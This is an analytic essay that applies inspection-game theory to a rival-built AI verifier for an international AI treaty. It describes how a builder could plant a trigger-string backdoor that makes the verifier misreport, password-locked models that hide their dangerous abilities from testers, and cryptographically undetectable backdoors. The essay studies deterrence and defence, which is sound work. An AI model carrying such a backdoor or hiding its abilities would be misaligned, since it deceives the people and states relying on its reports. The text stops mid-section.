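# Inspection games and deterrence when a rival builds the verifier

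## Relying on a verifier that a rival built

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear treaties rely on satellites, on-site inspectors and careful accounts of material. Verifying an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would require inspecting data centres, where the forbidden act may be a computation that looks like any other from outside, and where neither side wants foreign inspectors reading its models and code. An AI system could do the inspecting instead, but a rival that builds the system could also build in a way to stop it from detecting violations.

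The other side may be able to rely on the system without proving it clean, if it has a fair chance of finding a hidden trick and the penalty is heavy enough to deter the builder from hiding one. Whether this works is partly a mathematical question, and game theorists have studied closely related problems since the 1960s.

China and the United States, the two most likely parties, have so far agreed on little that calls for a verifier. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A hotline doesn't need a verifier, but a limit on what each country may train or deploy would.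 Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-centre computation are unverifiable today but could become verifiable with a few years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss approaches of varying maturity for these two countries, and the difficult question of how rivals can do verification research that both trust.

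### One verifier, two states

Suppose that states A and B agree not to train AI models above a certain size without first testing them for dangerous abilities. A builds an AI verifier, and copies of it run in both states' data centres. The copies read the code, data and activity logs, and send out only reports of violations. B built no part of the verifier but has to rely on it. A is the builder and B is the relying party.

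The verifier's output is deliberately narrow because whatever a state reveals to show that it is complying may also expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. In one of their schemes, human assessors work inside a neutral data centre and send out a single bit per judgment, compliant or not. With so little information, B usually receives no report of a violation, and it can't tell whether an honest verifier is watching a compliant data centre or a compromised verifier is watching a violation.

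Proposals close to this example already exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a mutually trusted AI system that would evaluate each side's models and disclose only the verdict. They think this system would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI. They also assume that the people trying to subvert verification work for well-resourced states, which is the right assumption for A.

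A might plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the verifier misreport on a signal A controls. For instance, A could put a particular string of characters into the settings of a forbidden training run, and the verifier would then class the run as permitted. It would work perfectly on every input without the string, in A's data centres as well as B's. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) calls this danger "verification backdoors" and notes that the difficulty of hiding one would vary greatly with the mechanism. It suggests developing the whole system in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Its discussion assumes joint development, and B's position is worse because A worked alone.

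B can hardly check the verifier's hardware by taking it apart. Harack and colleagues regard it as infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might do it would destroy the chip. Software is easier to copy and test, but testing may miss a related trick they describe, in which a model's dangerous abilities stay locked until someone supplies a password. Ordinary attempts to draw those abilities out might fail because the locked model shows no trace of them to amplify. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test. So B will probably never be able to prove that the verifier is clean, and has to settle for a chance of discovering that it isn't.

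### Two layers of checking

The verifier inspects the states for treaty violations, and B inspects the verifier for a backdoor. These inspections are easy to confuse, but they have separate success rates, and a high rate in one is no evidence of a high rate in the other. If none of the violations that B stages as a test carry A's signal, the verifier might catch 99 of every 100 and still contain a backdoor that B has one chance in a thousand of finding.

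The discovery probability, *d*, is the chance that B's inspection of the verifier finds a planted backdoor and traces it to A. Tracing matters because A may suffer very little if it can pass the flaw off as a programming mistake or blame it on a third party's hackers.

If A hides a backdoor in the verifier and B never finds it, B has almost no chance of detecting A's violations, while A can still detect B's as well as before. This is why a backdoor in a verifier can be worth more to A than a single concealed data centre.

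Harack and colleagues treat inspecting the verifier's software as a case of the old question "Who watches the watchers?" They warn of an infinite regress, since B's tools for examining the verifier may need examining too. They offer several partial solutions. Neutral states could receive deeper access than either rival would grant the other. Several parties could write competing evaluation programs and compare the outputs. Or the parties could randomly replace pieces of the secret code with publicly developed ones and treat a sharp change in behaviour as a warning. None of these ends the regress, and Harack and colleagues leave a robust solution to others.

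Sources other than technical tests can also raise *d*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of evidence about compliance, three of which come from people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The paper proposes these for catching treaty violations, but an engineer who helped to plant a backdoor can reveal it just as well, even when no test would have found it. It is unclear how much such sources add, as Baker and colleagues concede, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

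### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector with limited means and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody is trying to hide them. The distinction also applies to software. Testing that finds nine in ten accidental bugs may find far fewer backdoors, because whoever planted them knew about the testing.

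The models grew out of arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Dresher analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban (*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, 1962). Dresher already allowed for an opponent who tampers with the pool from which the inspector draws samples. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes two later shifts in the research. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it turned to accounting for nuclear material, and so to measurement error and statistics. From about 1985 it centred on treaties covering missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. The same mathematics spread to auditing, insurance and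 environmental control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

In the simplest version of the running example, each side has two choices. A either plants a backdoor in the verifier or builds it honestly, and B either inspects the verifier or doesn't. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and we assume for now that an inspection always finds a backdoor if there is one. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

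| | B inspects | B does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **A plants a backdoor** | −9, −2 | 1, −21 |
| **A builds honestly** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Inspecting lowers B's payoff by 1. If B discovers a backdoor, the trouble and delay lower it by 1 more, and a backdoor that B misses lowers it by 21.

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B never inspects, A's best response is to plant the backdoor, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If A plants the backdoor, B's best response is to inspect. But if B inspects, A does better to build honestly, and if A builds honestly, B does better to save the cost of inspecting. So in every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, call this clash of interests the key feature of inspection games.

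The solution is for both players to randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each player uses a randomised strategy and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Here, B inspects 10% of the time and A plants a backdoor 5% of the time. At an inspection rate of 10%, A's average payoff from a backdoor is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, the same as its payoff from honesty. At a backdoor rate of 5%, B loses 1.05 on average whether it inspects or not. For example, B could pick updates at random from a long series of verifier updates and examine them fully. A would still plant a backdoor in one update out of twenty on average.

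That residue depends on the order of moves. Suppose B can commit itself by announcing a randomised plan first, with no way to go back on it. Von Stengel (2016) found in *Recursive inspection games* that the same schedule of inspections that would be used without commitment then leads the inspectee to act legally for as long as inspections remain.

Real inspections also make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm accuses a party that did nothing wrong, and a missed violation clears a party that did. Both occur in both layers. The verifier may report a lawful training run or overlook a forbidden one, and B may take an innocent quirk in A's code for a backdoor or fail to see a real one. When B inspects the verifier, the false alarm probability, α, is the chance that B judges an honest builder to have cheated, and 1 − *d* is the chance that a real backdoor goes unpunished because B doesn't find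 it.

### When honesty pays for the builder

Let *G* be what A gains from a backdoor that B never discovers, and *P* what A loses if B does discover it, both measured against honest building, which counts as zero. Leave false alarms aside. If discovery cancels the gain, a backdoor brings A an average of

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dP*.

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, and rearranging gives

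*d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state under an arms-control treaty. With *G* = 1 and *P* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, which is the inspection rate in the equilibrium above. If *P* rises to 99, the threshold falls to 1/100. Deterrence appeals to B because even a search that misses the backdoor 99 times out of 100 would be enough to deter A, provided that A's penalty for discovery is 99 times its gain from success.

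Discovery doesn't always cancel the gain. If B finds the backdoor while testing the verifier before installation, A has won nothing from it. If B finds it two years later, A may have trained the forbidden models already, and no penalty will untrain them. A then keeps *G* and pays the punishment on top, so that a backdoor brings *G* − *dP* on average and honesty pays when

*d* ≥ *G*/*P*.

Avenhaus gives an everyday example of this arithmetic in ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who dodges the fare keeps that saving even if caught and pays the fine separately, so dodging no longer saves money on average once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. The two conditions differ only in how they count the loss. A builder who keeps *G* and pays *P* has a net loss of *P* − *G*, and putting that into the earlier formula gives *G*/*P*.

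| Penalty *P* (with *G* = 1) | *d* needed if discovery cancels the gain | *d* needed if A keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Which case applies matters a great deal when penalties are light but hardly at all when they are heavy. If A keeps a gain larger than the punishment, even certain discovery will not deter it.

B catches A only if it examines the right version of the verifier, finds the backdoor and traces it to A, so *d* depends on all three steps. The general model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues includes the chance that an inspection succeeds. With *P* = 9, if an examination finds the backdoor half the time and B can always trace it, B must examine 20% of the updates to reach a *d* of 10%. If an examination finds the backdoor only one time in twenty, *d* is 5% even when B examines every update.

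Deterrence also depends on A's estimate of *d*. If A believes that its backdoor will pass B's tests, A will plant it, however good the tests are. A may also overestimate *d*, so a bluff about B's abilities might work for a while. Munich's figures give some reason for caution about estimates made on paper. According to Avenhaus, the fare, the fine and the frequency of checks there roughly satisfied the formula, yet the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, when in equilibrium they should have covered it. He suggests this is partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the check begins. A builder who knows how B tests has the same advantage, so the relevant *d* is the one B achieves against an opponent who has studied its methods.

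When *d* = 0, A never incurs the penalty, so the average payoff from a backdoor is *G* whatever the value of *P*. No finite penalty deters a builder who is certain of escaping discovery. For any *d* above zero, a penalty of *P* = *G*(1 − *d*)/*d* is enough in theory, but it rises steeply as *d* falls, reaching 99 times the gain at a *d* of 1% and 9,999 times at 0.01%. If B knows only that *d* lies between zero and 5%, it cannot name a penalty that is sure to be enough.

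Everything above concerns A's incentives. B has to decide separately whether to accept the verifier, because B bears the loss if the deterrent fails.

### Three answers to the builder's offer

B might rely on deterrence alone and accept the verifier. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives this position some support. It argues that verification of an agreement not to build superintelligence could be far from perfect and still sustain cooperation, because a race would be so dangerous for everyone in it. Harack and colleagues add that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. B might instead refuse to rely on any verifier that a rival built. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips, and they describe separate monitoring devices that both sides would vet. Or B might accept A's verifier only together with checks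 of known strength, so that both states can calculate a minimum value for *d*.

The disagreement is largely about facts: how often testers find hidden behaviour in AI models, whether governments punish the cheating they discover, how false alarms affect an arrangement that depends on threats, whether heavier penalties reduce cheating in practice, and how much one undetected cheat is worth. If *P* stays at 99, raising *G* from 1 to 99 increases the *d* that B needs from 1% to 50%.

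## The case that a modest chance of discovery is enough

B doesn't have to prove that the verifier is clean if the risk of discovery persuades A to leave it clean. Nuclear safeguards have rested on this idea since the early 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It can't examine everything, and Avenhaus and Krieger quote its aim of deterring states "by the risk of early detection". The inspections succeed if a state decides that diverting material isn't worth the risk, even though it might get away with it.

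To deter A from putting a backdoor in the AI verifier, B would publish a plan of random audits and bind itself to carry it out. B would also make sure that A would lose far more from being caught than it could gain from a backdoor. A can work this out for itself, so B relies on A's self-interest rather than its good character. Supporters of this view can also point to problems with the alternatives. If B builds the verifier, A has the same worry about B, and if nobody builds one, there may be no agreement to verify.

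### Announcing the inspections

When A and B choose at the same time, some cheating remains. In the earlier example, B inspects 10% of the time, A plants a backdoor 5% of the time, and B loses 1.05 on average.

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) offers a way out of this, based on a difference between the two players. An inspector can announce its odds of inspecting in advance, as B can by saying publicly that it will inspect 11% of releases. The other player has already promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to cheat, for example by announcing that it will put a backdoor in 5% of releases.

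Suppose B announces 11% and can't go back on it, an arrangement called inspector leadership. A backdoor now brings A an average of 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10, and honesty brings it zero, so A builds honestly every time. B loses only the cost of inspecting, which averages 0.11. It inspects barely more often than before, but its average loss falls by about nine tenths. In theory even 10% would be enough, although A would then be indifferent between honesty and a backdoor. Von Stengel argues that we should still expect A to comply, because B could otherwise make honesty the better choice by raising the rate very slightly.

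It is hard for B to make a commitment it can't go back on. Once A has settled on honesty, every inspection wastes B's money, so B will be tempted to skip a few. If A suspects this, the two are back in the game where some cheating remains. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that calls for an inspection with a verifiable probability. A and B could hold a public draw after each release of the verifier, and B could pay an independent team for the audits years ahead, so that skipping one would save no money.

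Various international safeguards systems already do something like this by notifying the inspected party of the procedure in advance, according to Avenhaus and Okada (1992) in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) note in *Inspector Leadership* that much of the older theory assumed the inspected party would cheat and dealt only with how soon the inspector would notice, whereas in practice the inspected party complies in the vast majority of cases. A theory of deterrence can account for that compliance, which is another reason to take the idea seriously. But the compliance doesn't show that deterrence caused it, since many of these states may never have wanted to cheat.

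False alarms complicate the result but don't overturn it. In Avenhaus's model of an arms-control treaty, where the inspector sometimes accuses an innocent state, the state sometimes cheats if both sides move at once. It complies if the inspector first chooses how readily to raise an alarm and credibly announces that choice. Avenhaus and Okada extend the analysis to inspections over many stages and find that, if timing doesn't affect the payoffs, the inspector can choose its whole procedure based on the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation.

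### Two releases and one audit

In the examples so far, B could always inspect again. In Dresher's 1962 model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows how many inspections remain and learns of each one as it happens, so he can wait until the inspector has none left.

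Dresher solved the game for a penalty equal to the gain, and for an inspectee who cheats either once or as often as possible. Von Stengel allows other penalties, any number of intended violations, and a different reward for each. In our example, *n* is the number of releases left, *m* is the number of audits B has left, and *k* is the number of backdoors A still plans to plant. A gains a reward *r* if the next backdoor succeeds and loses *b* times *r* if B catches it, so the penalty factor *b* is the ratio *P*/*G*. The game ends if B catches A, and otherwise continues with one fewer release.

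Let *w*(*n*, *m*, *k*) be A's expected gain from that point on. In the basic version, B loses whatever A gains. Each cell below shows A's expected gain, given what both sides do with the next release.

| | A builds honestly | A plants a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| **B audits** | *w*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1, *k*) | −*b* × *r* |
| **B does not audit** | *w*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k*) | *r* + *w*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k* − 1) |

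Three of the cells contain a smaller version of the same game, which is what makes the model recursive. The smallest versions are easy. If B has an audit for every remaining release, A stays honest and gains nothing. If B has no audits left, A plants every backdoor it has time for. Von Stengel works up from these cases to an exact formula. When A intends a single backdoor with a reward of 1, its expected gain is

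*w*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *s*(*n*, *m*) = *b*ᵐ + C(*n*, 1)*b*ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *m*), and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. B should audit the next release with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*).

In the smallest interesting case, A issues one release in January and another in February, and B can audit only one of them. A learns whether B audited the January release before it finishes the February one. Let *x* be the chance that B audits in January. If A plants its backdoor in January, B catches it with probability *x*, and A's average payoff is (1 − *x*) − *bx*. If A waits and B has used up its audit, A can plant the backdoor in February with no risk. If B still has its audit, it will certainly use it in February, so A stays honest. A's average payoff from waiting is therefore *x*.

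B does best to make these two payoffs equal, because A will take whichever is larger. Setting (1 − *x*) − *bx* = *x* gives *x* = 1/(*b* + 2), which is also A's expected gain. When *b* = 1, B audits in January with probability 1/3, and A gains 1/3 on average. When *b* = 9, both numbers fall to 1/11. B audits January's release less often when the penalty is heavier because a small risk is then enough to deter A in January, and B can save its audit for February, when A would otherwise face no audit.

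In a longer series, a few audits remove most of A's expected gain. With twelve monthly releases and *b* = 9, a single audit leaves A an expected gain of 0.52. B would use that audit on each of the first eleven releases with probability 1/21 and on the last with probability 10/21. Two audits reduce A's gain to 0.22, three to 0.07 and four to 0.01.

Von Stengel's formula also suits B because B can't know how many backdoors A intends or whether A has already got one through, and B's best plan doesn't depend on either. This holds only if the penalty for each backdoor is proportional to what that backdoor would have won. If A faced the same penalty for a trivial backdoor as for a decisive one, B's best plan would generally depend on A's past successes.

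### Never running out of audits

Inspector leadership deters A less completely here than in the one-shot game, because A stays honest only until B runs out of audits. With *b* = 9, there is a 1/11 chance that B audits January's release, finds it clean, and then has to accept February's release unexamined, in which case A plants its backdoor in February's release.

Commitment still greatly reduces B's average loss. Suppose that B loses 1 from an undiscovered backdoor and 0.5 from a discovered one, since discovery also means that the arrangement has failed. By von Stengel's formulas, B loses an average of 0.67 in the two-release game without commitment and 0.09 with it.

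B can do better still by fixing the rate of inspection instead of the number of inspections, which von Stengel mentions as a possible treaty term. If B audits each release with an independent probability of 11%, a backdoor in either January or February loses A money on average, whatever happened before. B carries out an average of 0.22 audits over the two months, compared with one in the original game, but must be able to audit both releases in case both are selected.

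Secrecy would also help. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish on-site inspections, which the inspected party can watch, from remote surveillance, which it may not notice. B has its own copy of the verifier and can examine it in secret. If A can't tell which release B has chosen, B can toss a coin to choose between January and February. A backdoor in either month then gives A an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4. B could seal the result of the toss and open it in March to show that it kept to the plan. B can also keep old releases and audit them later, whereas a customs inspector can't search last month's boats. A late discovery may not cancel A's gain, but the chance of one means A must wait longer to be safe.

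### When an audit can miss

Von Stengel assumes that an audit always finds a violation in the period it covers. This is reasonable when inspectors search a smuggler's boat, but quite unreasonable for a backdoor in an AI system. So let *f* be the chance that an audit finds an existing backdoor and traces it to A.

In the two-release game, a backdoor planted in January now brings A 1 − *xf*(1 + *b*). Waiting still brings it *x*, provided that the certainty of an audit in February is enough to keep A honest. Making the two equal gives

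*x* = 1/(1 + *f*(1 + *b*)),

which is again A's expected gain. The formula holds while *f*(1 + *b*) is at least 1. Below that, A will plant a backdoor even in a release that it knows B will audit, and B can do no better than toss a coin between the months. A's expected gain is then 1 − *f*(1 + *b*)/2.

| Chance that an audit finds the backdoor (*f*) | A's gain, *b* = 1 | A's gain, *b* = 9 | A's gain, *b* = 99 |
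|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Deterrence depends only on the product *f*(1 + *b*). An audit that finds one backdoor in ten, with a penalty of 99 times the gain, deters A exactly as well as a perfect audit with a penalty of 9 times the gain. This is probably the best argument for the deterrence position, because B may not know how to build a better audit but might be able to negotiate a heavier penalty.

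The exchange has limits even inside the model. B has to know that *f* isn't close to zero, and repeating a weak audit doesn't help if every repetition misses the same things. The model also assumes that somebody will impose the penalty. In some versions of the game without commitment, a heavier penalty doesn't change the rate of cheating.

### Sampling records

Partial checks help nuclear inspectors more than these figures suggest, because a state that diverts material usually has to falsify more than one record. The handbook survey by Avenhaus and colleagues treats verifying such data as one of the main practical uses of inspection games. In the simplest version, attribute sampling, the inspector checks a random selection of items, each of which is either correct or falsified.

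Suppose a plant keeps 100 records and has falsified 5 of them, and the inspector checks 20. The plant escapes only if all 5 falsified records are among the 80 that the inspector leaves alone. The chance of that is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

So the inspector has about a 68% chance of catching at least one falsified record after checking only a fifth of all the records. If the plant has falsified 10, the chance rises to about 90%. At 68%, a penalty of about half the gain is enough to deter the plant.

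The plant's operator would like to falsify fewer records, but would then have to hide more material in each, and large discrepancies are easier to notice. Avenhaus and Okada describe a state that faces this tradeoff when deciding how much of a fixed total to divert at each stage. The inspector benefits because a bomb requires a certain amount of material, and every kilogram taken has to be hidden in someone's records.

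This arithmetic doesn't help B against a backdoor, because A needs only one to hide every forbidden training run. If the backdoor were one falsified record among 100, checking 20 would have only a 20% chance of finding it, and B would need a penalty of 4 times the gain, rather than half the gain as before.

Even 20% is far too high, because it assumes that B can list the places where a backdoor might be and recognise one when it looks. When B tests the verifier from outside, it samples inputs, and the verifier misbehaves only on inputs that contain A's signal. If the signal is a string of 16 characters from an alphabet of 64, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible strings. A tester who tried a billion of them every second for a century would cover about four in every hundred billion. B might do much better by studying the code and the model's internal workings, but its chance of success would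 then depend on how good its methods are and could not be calculated from a sampling formula.

Sampling might still catch A using the backdoor, because the verifier issues a false verdict each time A hides a training run. If A had falsified 5 of 100 verdicts and B could re-examine a random 20 of the 100, B would again have a 68% chance of catching at least one. But B would need a way to recognise violations without the verifier's help. A would also have to cheat repeatedly, and it may want only one forbidden run.

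### Spreading or concentrating the effort

B has to decide where its testers should spend their limited time. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, study a similar problem for the IAEA. They ask how an inspector should divide fixed resources among several independent inspectees, and what the minimum resources needed to deter them all would be. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, return to how to divide verification resources among the states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

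Whether B should spread or concentrate its effort depends on how the chance of discovery grows with effort. Suppose A releases two modules of the verifier on the same day and could hide a backdoor in either, and B's team has four weeks to inspect them. If the team would find a backdoor in a module 30% of the time after four weeks' work on it and 20% of the time after two, B should split the time evenly, because A then faces a 20% risk of discovery in either module. If B instead spent all four weeks on one module chosen at random, the risk would be half of 30%, or 15%.

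But the team might need most of a month just to understand a module, so that two weeks would find a backdoor only 5% of the time. Splitting the time would then leave A with a 5% risk, while spending all four weeks on a randomly chosen module would still give 15%. With a penalty of 9 times the gain, A needs to face a risk of at least 10%, so B would deter A only by concentrating its effort, and only if A doesn't know which module B will choose. This case seems closer than the first to work on large AI models, where a shallow look may reveal almost nothing, so a few deep audits at random would deter better there than a routine check of everything.

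### A race that neither side wants

The analysis so far assumes that A would gain from an undiscovered backdoor. *The Manhattan Trap* challenges that assumption for an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. It starts from beliefs that might lead a government to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. It argues that the same beliefs imply that racing would be disastrous for any state that tried it. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. Its builders might lose control of a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overturn their own country's political order.

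According to the paper, the two states are in a trust dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *q* be the chance that the other side is complying. Holding back then brings an average of 10*q*, while racing brings 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, so a state could have good reason to comply even if it thought the other side was probably cheating. The paper's case for accepting imperfect verification is based on this calculation.

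The threshold of 1/9 depends on the payoffs, though, and two of them are questionable. A state that holds back alone gets 0, only 1 less than it would get in a race. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, being the only state without it could be much worse than that. If the 0 were −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be 86% sure that the other side will hold back before doing so itself. The paper's defense would presumably be that a race is also close to the worst outcome, which is plausible if the risk of war or loss of control is very high.

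The payoff from racing alone matters even more. If it is 2, compared with 10 for mutual restraint, a successful backdoor would leave A worse off than honesty, because A should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. *G* would be negative, and B would not need a high chance of discovery or a heavy penalty. If the payoff were 9, each state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other was complying to prefer restraint. If it were above 10, each state would prefer to cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying.

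The inspection games deter A with a penalty many times larger than its gain, but *The Manhattan Trap* argues that realistic commitments between states are unlikely to change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Its case for imperfect verification depends on A not wanting to cheat, and verification then serves mainly to show each side that the other doesn't want to either. The paper suggests that this trust could reinforce itself as both sides keep to the treaty. It also predicts that satellites would spot the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, and that whistleblowers and outside auditors would add to the evidence. If B's confidence came mostly from such sources, a compromised verifier would do less damage.

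One of the paper's examples shows how the preference for restraint can fail. The United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds one. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as catastrophe. A government that cares only about survival will build. Even very imperfect verification could reverse this decision by reducing the 20% to below 10%. But that reduction is enough only for a government that sees superintelligence purely as a danger. If the government also expects large benefits from building first, the 20% may have to fall much further, and if the benefits are large enough, it would build even if it were certain that China wouldn't.

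The paper's optimism applies only to superintelligence. It argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. The agreement between A and B, which requires safety tests before large training runs, covers systems that either state might be very glad to have. A could skip the tests, finish a few months earlier, and reasonably expect to come out ahead.

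## The case against relying on a rival's verifier

Deterrence works only if B can keep the discovery probability, *d*, above some known level. Opponents of relying on a rival's verifier doubt that B can do this. A may be able to build a backdoor that B's tests are no more likely to find than a guess, and B can't match a penalty to a probability it doesn't know. Opponents can also point out that rival states have nearly always done their own inspecting, and that B could help build the verifier or build its own.

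### A backdoor that no efficient test reveals

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may hold a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant a backdoor of this kind that the customer cannot detect. B is in the bank's position, except that its model judges training runs instead of loan applications.

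Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether B receives a model from an agreed, honest training method or one from A's dishonest method. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient test lets B identify which it received noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition covers all such tests, including those that nobody has invented yet.

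How much the proof covers depends on B's access to the model. With black-box access, B can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The result then applies to every kind of model and, like most of modern cryptography, assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. With white-box access, B receives the training data and the complete description of the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The white-box result is much stronger, but its proof covers only two simple learning methods, both of which produce networks with a single hidden layer. For one method, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a particular kind of faint pattern is hard to find in random data.

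Full access may help B even against the black-box kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone who reads the whole model still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. But they don't try to hide the backdoor's mechanism, so a careful reader might notice a component that doesn't belong. That would be enough for B to reject the verifier, though perhaps not to impose a heavy penalty on A.

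### Why a heavier penalty doesn't help

A test may still flag a verifier that has an undetectable backdoor, but it will flag honest verifiers about equally often. B can therefore increase *d* through testing only by increasing α, the chance of condemning an honest builder, by almost the same amount.

This removes the effect of the penalty. A backdoor brings A an average of (1 − *d*)*G* − *dP*, as before, while honest building now costs it an average of α*P*. Honesty pays when

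(*d* − α)*P* ≥ (1 − *d*)*G*.

If *d* equals α, the left side is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter A. Suppose *G* is 1, *P* is 99, and B's test condemns 10% of all verifiers, clean or not. An honest A loses 9.9 on average and a dishonest A loses 9.0. A would probably decline to supply a verifier on these terms, but if it does supply one, it is better off including the backdoor.

### How much of this applies to a real verifier

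An AI system that reads code and activity logs would be vastly larger than the one-layer networks in the 2022 white-box proof, and its builder would train it by gradient descent, which makes a long series of small adjustments to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open how far such a backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of the two white-box cases, someone without the key can produce misleading inputs at least as well as the builder can, so the key gives the builder no advantage.

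Later papers have extended the theory. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) examines whether white-box undetectability is possible for more general models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its method works for a class of language models but is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models have to contain deliberately scrambled code. Their own proof covers a class of deep networks and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could let a forbidden training run pass for a permitted one. But the proof requires a first layer that stays random and fixed throughout training, and it limits how much the later layers can distort distances. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions.

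B can make some use of such limits, because a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest method of building the verifier. If the honest method produces scrambled code, a scrambled backdoor doesn't stand out. B could insist on a method that produces no scrambled code and leaves A fewer places to hide anything. B could then reject any verifier that departs from that method.

Restricting A to supplying training data would help further. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. The backdoor works only if the model can learn the attacker's signal from those examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion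 parameters, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the signal was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

The result is of limited help to B because B would need examples of A's signal, which it is unlikely to have until it has caught A using the backdoor. Kaneko also excludes builders who edit the weights directly or control the randomness in training, and a state that builds the whole verifier can do both.

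Nobody has proved that A could hide an undetectable backdoor in the kind of verifier this agreement needs, but B needs a guarantee that it could find a backdoor, and nobody has proved that either. Researchers have measured how often auditors find hidden behaviour in test models, but a high detection rate against one way of hiding it doesn't set a lower limit on *d*, the probability of detection, against another.

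### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

If B could make any backdoor useless, *G* would fall to zero and B wouldn't need to deter A. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

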